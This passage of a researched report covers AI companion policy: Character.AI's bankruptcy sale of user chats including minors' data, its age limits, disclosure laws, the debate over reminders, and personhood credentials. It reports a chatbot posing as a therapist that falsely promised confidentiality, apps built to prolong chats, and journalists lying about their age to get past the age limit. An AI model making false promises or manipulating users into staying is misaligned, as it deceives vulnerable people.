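Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the buyer, and that Character.AI revealed this only after the judge made it a condition.

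In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that chat histories will go to the buyer along with the platform, so people can keep talking to their characters. Disney would separately pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Neither sale was final as of 5 December. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around the end of the month.

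The records for sale cover more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). They include the chats, location-related data, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. They argued that state law forbids the company to sell users' chats, particularly sensitive ones and those that people wrote as minors. They also objected that the original terms of sale didn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections.

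The company has since said that it will not give the buyer any accounts of under-18s or data associated with them, and that the buyer is committed to high standards of privacy. Excluding those accounts may not protect everything that people wrote as children. A girl who confided in a character at 15 and is now 18 has an adult's account, and so does a 14-year-old who lied about his age.

*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot posing as a therapist that told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Unlike a friend, a chatbot cannot guarantee such a promise, because it has no control over what happens to the company's records.

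### Keeping under-18s out

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these users to two hours of such chats a day, then ended them that November. The company also introduced a system for estimating users' ages. In a statement quoted in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026), it called these measures "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more cautious than those of its competitors.

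CBS News journalists tested the limit in December 2025 and found they could easily reach the adult version by lying about their age. When they typed that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and carry on chatting. One newsroom's test can't show how many teenagers got round the limit, and the company may have tightened its checks since.

The limit could also hurt some of the teenagers it did keep out. Nolan reports that lawyers for the families suing the company worried about suddenly cutting off young people who had come to depend on its chatbots. The distress among Replika and GPT-4o users suggests the worry is reasonable, although most of those users were adults. To judge the policy's effect on human contact, researchers would have to find out what the teenagers did instead, such as calling a friend or installing another companion app.

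Stricter age checks would stop more children from lying but would also require everyone to hand over more information. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a company that handled its customer support and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent the photographs to prove their age.

### Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves

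Several governments now require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

| Place | Status | Duty to tell users |
|---|---|---|
| New York | In force since November 2025 | Tell every user of an AI companion at the start, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Tell anyone who could reasonably mistake the companion for a person. Remind known minors at least every three hours that it is AI, and to take a break |
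| China | In force since July 2026 | Tell users of humanlike services that they are dealing with AI. The published draft added a reminder after two hours of continuous use |
| European Union | In force since August 2026 | Design AI systems that deal directly with people so that they say so by the first interaction, unless it is obvious |

The two American laws also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. New York's attorney general can seek fines of up to $15,000 a day. In California, people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies that offer AI companions in California must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports probably won't show whether the referrals help.

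Meta had already put a notice at the start of Wongbandue's conversation, which, at a thousand words, was probably too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. A rule requiring chatbots to answer truthfully when asked whether they are real would have addressed his situation more directly. His daughter told Reuters she thought an honest answer would probably have deterred him.

The three-hour interval is also long compared with ordinary use. In testimony, Garcia cited public reports that people spent an average of more than two hours a day on Character.AI. Someone who used it for two and a half hours in one sitting would get no reminder after the first notice under New York's law, but would get one under a two-hour rule.

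China's draft, published in December 2025, came closest to addressing displacement itself. It would bar companies from designing products to replace social interaction or encourage addiction. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because a company can try to make conversations longer, as Chai did, without intending to replace anyone's friends. Regulators could more easily check whether an app presses people to stay when they say goodbye.

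### Whether reminders could do harm

The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeatedly reminding users of AI companions that they are talking to software may hurt the people the reminders are meant to protect. Most users already know this, and some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Someone who has nobody else may feel even more alone if reminded that their one source of support isn't a person, possibly while already in distress.

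The first step of the argument is well supported. One mourner of GPT-4o, who wrote "Rest in latent space, my love", knew what it was and loved it anyway. Latent space refers to the mathematical representations inside an AI model. The risk of distress is less certain. In De Freitas's experiments, most participants knew that they were talking to AI and still felt less lonely afterwards. But a reminder can still hurt someone who already knows, for example if it comes halfway through a conversation about their dead husband.

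In the experiment that comes closest to testing a notice, a banner warning about flattery had no clear effect on people's attitudes to a conflict. This is a reason to doubt that notices change behaviour much, but the banner didn't remind people that the chatbot was AI, and the participants weren't chosen for being isolated. For a better test, researchers could recruit lonely people who already use AI companions and randomly assign them to get a notice only at the start, repeated reminders, or an honest answer whenever they ask if they're talking to an AI. The researchers would then measure participants' distress and how often they saw other people.

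Until somebody runs that test, requiring an honest answer when someone asks seems the safer rule. It helps confused people who want to know, without interrupting those who already know. Young children and people with dementia may not think to ask, so they would still need a clear notice, preferably one that stays on the screen.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Disclosure laws depend on the operator's cooperation. The researchers who ran hidden AI accounts on Change My View broke the forum's disclosure rule, and a fraudster would have even less reason to obey a law. An alternative is to ask people to prove they are human, so an account without proof stands out.

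In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and others proposed "personhood credentials" that would do this without revealing anyone's name. An issuer such as a government checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have its credential, then gives them one to keep on their phone. When they join a website, the phone proves mathematically that they hold a valid credential, without revealing which one. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so companies can't combine their records to track the person.

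The limit of one credential per person would hinder bots. Someone who wanted to run 1,000 fake accounts on a site would need credentials from 1,000 people. If the site accepted credentials from five issuers, each person could get five, so the fraudster would need at least 200 people.

Some companies already offer a version of this. World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, photographs people's irises to check that each person registers only once. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting this data in Spain, partly because of complaints that it had registered children. After the Change My View experiment, Reddit said it would use outside services to confirm that some users are human, and that it did not want to know their names. In March 2026 it announced checks for accounts whose behaviour looks automated, so most users will not be checked.

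Even a perfect credential would prove only that a person had obtained it. The manager who has ChatGPT write his LinkedIn posts would pass verification, and so would anyone who let an AI agent use their account. People could also sell or rent out their credentials, and those who most need the money would be the most likely to. Verification would therefore reduce fake accounts more reliably than it would reduce AI text.

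Requiring people to prove they are human would be especially hard on those who need anonymity. A woman writing to r/SuicideWatch, or a gay teenager in a country that punishes homosexuality, might not trust an assurance that nobody can trace the proof back to them. A government that issued credentials could refuse them to its critics, and people without identity documents might not get one at all. If these people stopped posting, there would be less of the human conversation that the requirement is meant to protect.

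A platform could make proof optional and let readers choose to see only verified accounts. Nobody would have to prove anything to speak, but if most readers turned on the filter, hardly anyone would answer unverified people.
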